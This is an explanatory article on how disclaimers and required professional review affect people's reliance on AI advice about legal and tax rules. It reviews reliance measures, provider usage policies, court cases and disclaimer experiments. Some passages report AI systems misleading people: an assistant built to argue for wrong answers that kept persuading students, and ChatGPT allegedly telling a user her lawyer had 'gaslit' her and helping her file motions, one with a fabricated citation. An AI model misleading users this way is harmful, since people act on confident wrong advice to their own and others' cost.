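# How disclaimers and required human sign-off affect reliance on AI compliance advice

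## Compliance advice from AI, and how reliance on it is measured

Compliance advice explains what a rule requires, permits or forbids in a person's situation. The rule may be in a statute, a tax code or a regulator's handbook. People used to take such questions to a lawyer, an accountant or a government helpline. Many now ask an AI assistant, a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to write replies in ordinary language. An LLM learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. The replies are often right, but wrong ones tend to read just as smoothly, and the people asking are badly placed to notice errors because they usually don't know the rule.

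Providers, the companies or public bodies that offer an AI assistant, commonly guard against wrong answers in two ways. One is a general disclaimer, an identical notice on every answer that the AI may be wrong or is not giving professional advice. The other is sign-off, in which a qualified person, the reviewer, must approve an AI answer or draft before anyone acts on it. Both are meant to change how much people rely on the AI, and testing whether they do requires a way to measure reliance. Researchers developed most current measures on quizzes, fact-checking and estimation tasks, and few have tried them on questions about legal rules.

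### The café owner's question

Suppose a café owner in the United States asks an AI assistant whether her managers may share in the staff's tips, and it gives the plausible but wrong answer that they may if they also serve customers. Under the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, a manager may keep only a tip that a customer gives directly to the manager for service the manager alone provided. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #15B*, which summarizes the Act's rules on managers and tips, gives a nearly identical example. Cheng manages a café and serves at the counter alongside the staff, but may not keep any tips from the common jar because nobody can attribute them to Cheng's service alone.

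The details are easy to get wrong. A person counts as a manager if managing is their primary duty, they regularly direct at least two full-time employees (or the equivalent), and they can hire and fire or have real influence over those decisions. So the ban may not cover a "shift manager" with no say over hiring, and a flat "no" from the assistant would be wrong in that case. A real manager who works a whole shift as ordinary staff still can't share in the pool, according to a U.S. Department of Labor opinion letter described in the National Law Review, because the test covers the working week or longer. Where state and federal law differ, the department tells employers to follow whichever protects employees more, so the right answer also depends on where the café is.

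A general disclaimer would appear under the reply in the same words whatever the question. A specific warning identifies an answer, claim or kind of question that the assistant is likely to get wrong; here it might be a note that tip rules vary by state. The department's own fact sheet has a caveat that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". Sign-off could be required at either of two points. If the café's accountants run the assistant, one of them might have to approve the reply before the owner sees it. If she uses a public chatbot, she might need an employment lawyer's approval before she changes the payroll.

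*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisers that organisations offer to the public. It points out that human review can improve an answer before it reaches the user. A disclaimer doesn't change the answer, so it can only work by influencing what the user does next.

### Doubting, verifying and relying

If the owner reads the disclaimer, feels uneasy, and gives the managers their share anyway, the disclaimer has raised doubt but changed nothing else. A study could report that as a success if it measured doubt, or as a failure if it measured what the owner did.

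Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish doubt, verification and reliance. Doubt, which they call skepticism, is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the AI's answer change what one decides or does. Any of these can occur without the others. The owner might reject the reply on a hunch without checking it. She might also check it and still go wrong, for example by confirming on the federal fact sheet that her shift manager can join the pool when her state has a stricter rule. Because a check can miss the error, Blanchard and colleagues want researchers to record attempted and successful verification separately.

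People can doubt an answer and still use it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, and planted plausible false information in the LLM's replies. One pattern among participants who adopted much of that information was to hesitate and ask the LLM follow-up questions before adopting the false answer. Asking the same assistant again does not verify an answer, because it doesn't involve another source. A measure of doubt alone would therefore have classed these participants as careful.

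Over-reliance is following the AI when its advice is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Reviewers can make both kinds of error, by approving a bad draft or sending back a good one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes them more likely to approve.

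### Answer, see the advice, answer again

If the owner ends up agreeing with the assistant, her final answer alone doesn't show whether it persuaded her or she already thought so. Experimenters therefore have participants answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used some version of this two-stage method.

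Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the adviser's answer that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In an invented example, the owner believes she must keep tip records for two years, the assistant's answer is six, and she settles on three. Her weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25, where 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. A disclaimer is also a kind of description of the adviser, so this is some reason to expect it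 to lower the weight, though being told that an adviser is a novice is a much more direct warning than a standing notice on a screen.

The weight of advice is undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same, and it can become extreme when they are close. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) on admission-test puzzles and counting beans in a jar, one participant first guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped such outliers. Averages can also hide differences between people, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice, or from half the people ignoring it and half adopting it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits this point to the psychologists Soll and Larrick. Most importantly, the measure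 does not account for whether the advice was right.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method prompts people to think by making them commit to an answer first, a step many users of real assistants skip. The café owner may have had no view about tip pools before she asked, so two-stage experiments could well understate how readily someone like her follows the reply.

### Following good advice and resisting bad

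Many compliance questions have a yes-or-no answer, and there reliance comes down to switching or not switching. Researchers then set aside every case in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, because, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, explain, such cases do not clearly signal reliance. Among the disagreements that remain, Bo and colleagues compute two rates, adapting measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and then a ratio:

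- RLR (relative LLM reliance) = the share of helpful advice that people follow
- RSR (relative self-reliance) = the share of harmful advice that people resist
- ARR (appropriate reliance ratio) = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Since 1 − RSR is the rate at which people follow harmful advice, an ARR of 1 means they follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. An ARR above 1 is appropriate reliance as defined above. When a question has more than two options, the user and the AI can both be wrong. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance.

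An invented example illustrates these numbers. One hundred users disagree with the AI on a yes-or-no question about a rule. The AI is right in 60 cases and the user is right in the other 40. The experimenter first runs the test without a caveat, then repeats it with a caveat on 100 new but otherwise identical users.

| | Without caveat | With caveat |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (60 cases): users who switch to its answer | 48 | 36 |
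| AI wrong (40 cases): users who switch to its answer | 28 | 20 |
| RLR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| ARR | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Correct final answers | 60 | 56 |

The last row adds together the users who were right to switch and those who were right to keep their own answer. The total is 60 (48 + 12) without the caveat and 56 (36 + 20) with it. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju call this total, as a share of the disagreements, "accuracy with initial disagreement". The caveat kept eight people from adopting a wrong answer but also kept twelve from adopting a right one, so fewer people ended up right even though over-reliance fell and the ratio rose.

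In this example, the ratio improved while the outcome got worse because users became less willing to follow any advice, not better at telling good advice from bad. The switching rate fell from 80% to 60% for right answers and from 70% to 50% for wrong ones. The gap stayed at 10 points, but the same gap between smaller numbers gives a bigger ratio. If only 3 of the 60 and 1 of the 40 had switched, the ARR would be 2.0, but only 42 people would have the right answer. A study that reports the ratio without both rates and the final accuracy leaves out the information a provider most needs.

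Whether the caveat was a mistake depends partly on how often the AI is right when people disagree with it. With these rates, the caveat helps if the AI is right in fewer than half of the disagreements and hurts if it is right in more than half. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, the caveat would raise the number of correct answers from 45 to 53. So a caveat that helps users of a weak assistant can hurt users of a strong one, even if both groups respond to it in the same way.

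Whether the caveat is worth having also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, the caveat makes owners reject twelve right answers and eight wrong ones that they would otherwise have followed, so it is still worth having if following a wrong answer does more than one and a half times the harm of rejecting a right one. Over-reliance is not necessarily the more harmful error in legal matters, because an owner who rejects a correct "no, managers may not share" breaks the law, as does one who accepts a mistaken "yes".

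### Why stated trust is a poor stand-in

Asking users how much they trust the assistant would be easier than measuring their reliance on it, but trust is an attitude, and attitudes influence behaviour without determining it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and later researchers adopted this definition. The café owner may distrust the chatbot and follow it anyway because a lawyer would cost more than the tips are worth. She may also trust it highly only because it agreed with her.

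Measured trust in an AI is only loosely related to how much people rely on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who trusted the AI more also followed it more. The correlation was .425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed work on automation more broadly and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low".

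*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that students often followed an assistant they rated as unreliable. A group of 37 students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that had been instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time, and they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about, which partly explains why the assistant could still persuade them. Across the paper's four experiments, ratings mostly tracked reliance, so they have some value as a measure of it.

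When ratings and behaviour differed, though, the ratings were generally more sensitive. In an experiment that withheld the correct answers, participants could tell that the accurate assistant had made fewer errors than the inaccurate one, but this made no significant difference to how often they followed its advice. A questionnaire could therefore make a disclaimer look effective when it isn't, because users may report less trust but rely on the assistant as much as before. The condition without feedback is probably also closer to compliance advice, since the café owner won't learn whether an answer was wrong unless an employee complains or an inspector visits.

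*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust scales, cites a three-item scale that predicts people's intention to rely on AI, but warns that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment. For AI financial advice, a field fairly close to compliance, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) endorses measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, recording whether people accept, reject or verify the advice as well as what they say they intend to do. Such a record is hard to get outside the laboratory. Chat logs preserve what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that users' private beliefs and later decisions go largely unobserved. A provider can see that the owner typed "are you sure?", for example, but not who later received a share of the tips.

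## Why providers attach caveats and require professional review

The most obvious reason to warn users is that AI answers about rules are sometimes wrong. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues reported in *Hallucination-Free?* that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though both companies had built them to look up legal documents before answering. Today's models are much stronger, so those figures are a poor guide to current error rates. Official services, such as New York City's MyCity chatbot, have also given the public wrong answers.

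Most of the wording of providers' caveats comes from the law. Errors don't explain it, since weather forecasts are often wrong and don't come with advice to consult a professional.

### Advice that needs a licence

US states restrict the practice of law to people with a licence, though some once did not. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois required a licence. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and explained the licensing statute, the Attorney Act, as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". After companies began doing legal work without lawyers, Illinois passed a second statute in 1917 that bans corporations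 from providing legal services to customers. Such laws exempt people who represent themselves.

It is much less clear what counts as practising law. A legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) says the usual definition is what lawyers do, and that each state has its own version. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book about estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on free speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court cleared LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, because helping customers fill in forms with their own information was not legal advice.

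An AI assistant's reply to the café owner is harder to classify than a book or a form because it is about the managers she described and the state she named. The provider calls the reply "information" and suggests a lawyer to try to keep it within what is permitted, or at least to have an argument that it is.

Medicine has similar licensing rules. The rules for tax work are looser in the United States, where most states let anyone prepare a return or give tax advice for a fee. Only certain professionals, however, may freely represent clients before the tax agency. The difference matters because some providers' rules apply only to advice that requires a licence.

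### Professional duties and human oversight law

A lawyer or accountant who reviews an AI draft has professional duties regardless of the provider's terms. In a July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association told lawyers that they remain responsible for their work and must check AI output as closely as the task requires. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that an AI made up. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the courts treated these cases as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. A law firm therefore needs some form of sign-off even if its AI provider doesn't require it.

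European law also regulates the systems themselves. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the makers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and they should stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

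Most compliance advice probably falls outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and tools that help judges research and interpret the law. It does not include a chatbot that tells a business what the tip rules are. Article 50 does cover such a chatbot and requires that users know they are dealing with an AI, but users can know that without knowing whether the answer is right.

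The AI Act's oversight duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on that date in May 2026. Providers who ask for human review of legal answers today are therefore mostly doing so for reasons other than the Act.

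### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

OpenAI changed its rule on professional advice twice in about a year. From 29 October 2025, its policy barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal and medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government reported that some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on AI legal advice, but OpenAI said it had not changed how its models behave. In *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, Yona reports asking ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent and receiving one, with a note recommending a legal professional for "jurisdiction-specific language and requirements".

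The 2025 wording left it unclear whether people broke the rule by asking about their own legal problems. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, settle most of that doubt. The ban now covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so a lawyer might satisfy the requirement by reading every answer or by testing the tool before launch. A separate rule forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include law, employment, insurance and financial activities.

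Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, requires human review when someone uses the company's model, Claude, to advise an individual on their legal rights, legal obligations or own taxes, or to prepare a legal document or tax return for them to sign. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches the individual. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for accuracy, and the individual must be told that AI produced the advice.

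Anthropic's rule names taxes directly, so it covers an unlicensed tax adviser whom OpenAI's rule might miss. It also has wide exclusions. It doesn't require review of general information that explains a law "without applying it to the individual's circumstances", which is roughly the distinction made in licensing law. Internal drafts and research are also exempt until someone delivers the result as advice.

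It is less clear whether the requirements cover advice to firms. Anthropic's *usage policy update*, an earlier revision, applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing uses and left out dealings between businesses. The current text instead excludes "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual", so a question about a company's filing deadline would normally fall outside the requirement. The café owner's question is borderline if she runs the café in her own name, because the legal obligation is then hers personally.

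Google relies mostly on telling users not to depend on its answers. Its terms of service for US users (Google, 2026) say in capital letters, "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice", unless the terms for a particular service allow it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as law, employment and finance. It also bans misleading claims of expertise intended to deceive. Neither document requires a lawyer to review legal advice. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) were stricter about medicine and barred software developers from using Google's models to provide medical advice.

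On a plain reading, the three sets of rules would apply to the café as follows.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks a public chatbot about her own café | No review required | Probably no review required, since she is not advising anyone else | No review required, but the terms tell her not to rely on the answer |
| A software firm sells cafés an assistant that answers questions about tip law | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" if the advice needs a licence | A qualified person must review the advice if it concerns an individual's own obligations | No review required; no deceptive claims of expertise |
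| An AI agent changes a worker's pay on its own judgment | A human must review the change | A qualified person must review the change, and the worker must be told of the AI's role | A human must supervise if the change materially harms the worker's rights |

The asker in the first row is probably the least able to spot an error, yet none of the three companies clearly requires sign-off there, and she gets at most a caveat.

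### A notice, a contract term and a technical block

These rules differ in what happens when someone ignores them. Nothing happens to a user who ignores an on-screen notice to be careful. A contract term binds the customer who accepted it. For example, a business that breaks Google's terms may have to cover Google's costs if a third party sues over the breach. A technical block would prevent the act. An accounting firm could, for instance, set up its software so that clients can't see a draft until an accountant approves it.

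The review requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic are contract terms. OpenAI monitors use of its services and can withdraw access, though users can appeal. Anthropic has a team that looks for violations, and it may warn users or slow down, suspend or cut off their accounts. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated detection and human review. This kind of enforcement works best for misuse that is visible in the text, such as a request for malware. A provider can notice that a customer's app is handling thousands of legal questions, but it normally can't tell from the traffic whether a lawyer read each answer before the client did.

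Anthropic also blocks some outputs in real time, but these blocks filter content and don't check whether a reviewer has approved an answer. The company has stricter requirements for machinery. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed and force. Anthropic has no equivalent requirement for advice. A customer can meet the legal advice requirement with an office rule that somebody reads the drafts, and Anthropic relies on the customer to follow that rule.

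### Does a disclaimer protect the provider?

A provider's terms may protect it fairly well against claims by its own users. Google gives no warranty of accuracy and limits its total liability to the greater of $200 or the past year's fees, though not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct and only as far as the law allows. A malpractice claim also usually needs some agreement to give legal advice, as the ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government, and a provider that disclaims legal advice makes such an agreement hard to prove. Another lawyer in the same article, Oliver Roberts, thought OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking its terms, but he did not know whether the terms would be a sufficient defence.

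The best-known ruling against a chatbot's operator is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims case that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but it linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

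Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as a sign that disclosure gives an organisation only limited protection. The case supports that view indirectly, because Air Canada had no "this chatbot may be wrong" notice for the tribunal to weigh and failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Still, the airline lost even though its chatbot had linked to the right answer, which is more useful to a customer than a general disclaimer. An organisation answering questions about its own policies is in a weaker position than OpenAI or Google answering questions about the law in general, because customers have good reason to expect a company to know its own rules.

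A disclaimer helps even less when the provider's advertising contradicts it. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the company with deceiving customers. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order of 2025 requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company must also notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and the FTC wanted that notice to warn them about the limits of the law-related features. A caveat was therefore part of the remedy, although many customers had presumably already acted on the service's advice. The order concerns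 unsupported marketing claims and does not settle whether an AI may give legal advice.

### The claim that ChatGPT practised law

In a lawsuit now before a federal court in Chicago, Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, interfered with a contract and abetted an abuse of the courts by helping a woman named Graciela Dela Torre (*Nippon v. Open AI Complaint*, 2026). Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that the settlement prevented her from reopening it. Kalish relates that she then allegedly uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and wrote her own court papers with its help.

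The motion to reopen failed. According to the complaint, as summarised in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case before starting a new one. Nippon alleges that at least one citation was fabricated. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the company wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

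Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, and a contract ordinarily can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. ChatGPT's caveats may limit a user's claim, but they are a weak defence against a third party harmed by what the user did next. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on a different defence. Its motion argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). In a passage quoted by Kalish, the company adds that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge and intent required for abetting an abuse of process.

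Nippon replies that a company is responsible for its tools under product liability law, and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's. It also cites a report in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal during a hacking incident. Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too", since it praises ChatGPT in the same filings as a tool that widens access to justice. That seems a little harsh, because a self-help law book also widens access to justice and has no intent. But ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read your lawyer's letters and tell you he misled you, which is the same difficulty for OpenAI as in the licensing cases.

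Kalish writes that the case would be easy to decide if a friend had done for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did, because the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't cover their helpers. But Nippon sued under the Attorney Act, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 statute on corporations, which seems to fit better. The court could therefore dismiss the licensing claim on narrow grounds. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still undecided in October 2026.

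A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His suit may test the caveats more directly because the plaintiff is the user himself.

### Can the user plead reliance?

If a disclaimer moves responsibility away from the provider, the user takes on some of it, as US tax law shows. A taxpayer who underpays through negligence can owe a penalty of 20% of the underpaid amount. She escapes the penalty if she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and following a professional's advice can count as reasonable cause. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court set out the usual conditions for relying on such advice. The adviser must be a competent professional with enough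 expertise to justify the reliance, the taxpayer must have supplied the necessary and accurate information, and she must actually have relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

An AI assistant would have difficulty meeting the first condition, however good its answers are. Treasury regulations define advice for this purpose as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and the Tax Court has repeatedly refused to excuse people who blamed tax preparation software for their errors. If the assistant suggested seeing a tax professional and the taxpayer didn't, that caveat could make it harder for her to argue that she took reasonable care.

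If an accountant reviews the AI's draft with all the facts in hand and approves it, the client can plead reliance on the accountant. That protection doesn't depend on whether the accountant catches any errors, and the client needs it most when the accountant misses one. For a business with real money at stake, this may be reason enough to pay for review, whether or not review makes the answer more accurate.

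Answers from the government's own software don't bind the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, so a taxpayer who follows a wrong one still owes the tax and can't count on the answer to excuse a penalty. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied the agency's Interactive Tax Assistant. They found that such tools present complicated law as if it were simple, which sometimes makes the answers depart from the law. They are especially concerned that people who can afford an adviser get both tailored advice and a defence against penalties, while everyone else gets the free tool. The Department of Labor's fact sheet on tips isn't binding either, and it includes a caveat to that effect.

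### The pull in the other direction

Caveats also make a product look less capable, and users may tire of them or switch to a competitor that sounds more certain. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI. He thinks companies might be dropping disclaimers partly to win trust as they compete for users: "It's increasing the usage." His explanation is plausible, but he is guessing at the companies' motives from outside.

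Disclaimers have become less common, at least in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of models from several companies on health questions and medical images. The share of answers to health questions that contained a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, and models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Patients still can't tell which answers are wrong, although a company could argue that better answers need fewer warnings.

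A 2026 study, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, appears to contradict this, but the two studies counted different things. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 replies, 881 (97%) indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Sharma and colleagues had counted only acknowledgements that the AI isn't qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues rated each reply by the highest step it reached on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to urgent referral. They therefore counted a reply with both a disclaimer and a referral as a referral, so their figures don't show how many replies contained a disclaimer. Both results could be true of the same model if it had stopped saying it wasn't a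 doctor but still told patients to see one.

All four models gave firmer referrals as the cases became more urgent, although most low-urgency questions also drew one. Between 88% and 89% of replies from the three American models told the patient outright to see a professional, some of them urgently, compared with 74% for DeepSeek V3. Those rates are probably higher than they would be for health questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions from patients who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors who rated a sample ranged from moderate to substantial.

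Companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones. The researchers also queried the models outside the companies' apps, so their count excludes any fixed notice the apps display. A provider can remove every disclaimer from its model's replies and keep the one at the bottom of the screen, where it still supports a legal argument and is less of an obstacle to sales. Neither study included questions about law or tax. Yona's draft contract did include a caveat, but it is a single example from late 2025.

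## What general disclaimers do to reliance in experiments

In most experiments, a general disclaimer made no detectable difference to how far people followed the AI. Researchers ran these experiments on medical students, a university class, paid online participants and, in one case, people looking up tenancy law. One experiment found an improvement on one of its two tasks, and some of the others were too small to rule out a useful effect.

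### From the screen to the decision

A disclaimer helps the café owner only if she sees it, reads it, believes it applies to the reply in front of her, remembers it when she decides about the tips, and acts differently because of it.

It is hard to find out whether people take in a disclaimer, because asking them doesn't work well. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice about money, health and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. After each passage, people rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average was 3.40 for the bold version, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for the small print, and 3.12 for no disclaimer, and the differences were not statistically significant. People reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer,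 so their ratings are weak evidence of how much a real one influenced them.

A user who reads the notice may agree with it and still not apply it. An AI can make mistakes, but so can accountants, and a confident reply gives the owner no reason to think that it is one of the mistakes. Some readers trust the AI more because of the notice. One of Todkar's participants wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written science texts. A basic disclaimer made no difference to the text's credibility, but in the third experiment a notice about the AI's limitations raised it. A notice about the AI's strengths also raised it, so readers may have been responding to extra information of any kind rather than to candour.

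The owner might ask about tips on Monday and run the payroll on Friday. Most experiments ask for the decision almost immediately, so they don't test whether people remember the notice by the time they act. Even if she does remember it, she may not know what to do, because ChatGPT's notice tells her to check important information but not where to look or which part of the reply to doubt. If she can't check the answer, she can only follow it nervously or reject it without knowing whether it is wrong.

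### A notice that never changes

Repetition adds a further problem. Because a general disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, seeing it says nothing about the answer at hand. In terms of probabilities:

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(notice) = 1 × P(wrong) / 1 = P(wrong)

The notice can at most correct a user who underestimates how often the AI makes mistakes overall, and it mostly needs to do that once. After that, users rely on their own experience with the AI. If the owner has asked forty questions and noticed no errors, she has seen the notice forty times alongside an answer that seemed fine. It's reasonable for her to stop reading it, even if two of the answers were wrong.

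Loss of response to a repeated signal is called habituation, or alarm fatigue when the signal is a warning. Bo and colleagues expected it to affect the disclaimer in their experiment. They thought disclaimers would work best on new users or in tools people use only occasionally, and suggested varying the notice or showing it only where errors are especially common.

There is little direct evidence that people habituate to AI disclaimers. Todkar infers "banner blindness" from the influence ratings for passages about AI, which were 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 is too small to support that conclusion, and each participant saw only about ten passages. No experiment in this section followed participants for longer than a single session or assignment. Habituation to AI disclaimers is therefore very plausible, but it is a prediction based on other kinds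 of warning.

### Medical students and ambiguous cases

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice in a randomised trial. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each designed to contain signs of two possible diagnoses. Students chose one diagnosis, saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that explained why the other was correct, and could then choose again. One group saw the feedback with a prominent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and the other saw it without the notice.

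Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio for changing with the notice versus without it was 1.09, where 1 means no difference (p = .84). Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.46 to 2.59.

That interval is very wide. Starting from 15.3%, an odds ratio of 0.46 would lower the rate of changing to about 8%, and one of 2.59 would raise it to about 32%. (The conversion is approximate because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model, not directly from the two percentages.) The results are therefore consistent with a notice that does nothing, one that halves the rate at which students follow the AI, or one that doubles it. The estimate is imprecise because the trial was small. With 186 students and three cases, there were at most 558 decisions, and at these rates fewer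 than 90 of them were changes of diagnosis. The trial could easily have missed a large effect, so "Fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

Kıyak and colleagues give a reason to think the true effect is small. They argue that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a disclaimer could hardly lower their trust further. As evidence, they cite the average weight of advice, which was 0.15 in the trial, compared with 0.30 in earlier advice-taking research.

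The comparison is weaker than it looks because someone estimating a number can move a third of the way towards the advice, while a student choosing between two diagnoses can only stay (a weight of 0) or switch (a weight of 1). The average weight is therefore the share of students who switched, which is why it closely matches the change rates. A student whose confidence dropped from 90% to 60% would still count as having ignored the advice. So the low figure may reflect the two-way choice, or the students' attachment to an answer they had just given, as much as distrust of ChatGPT. A rate of 15% could also still fall somewhat.

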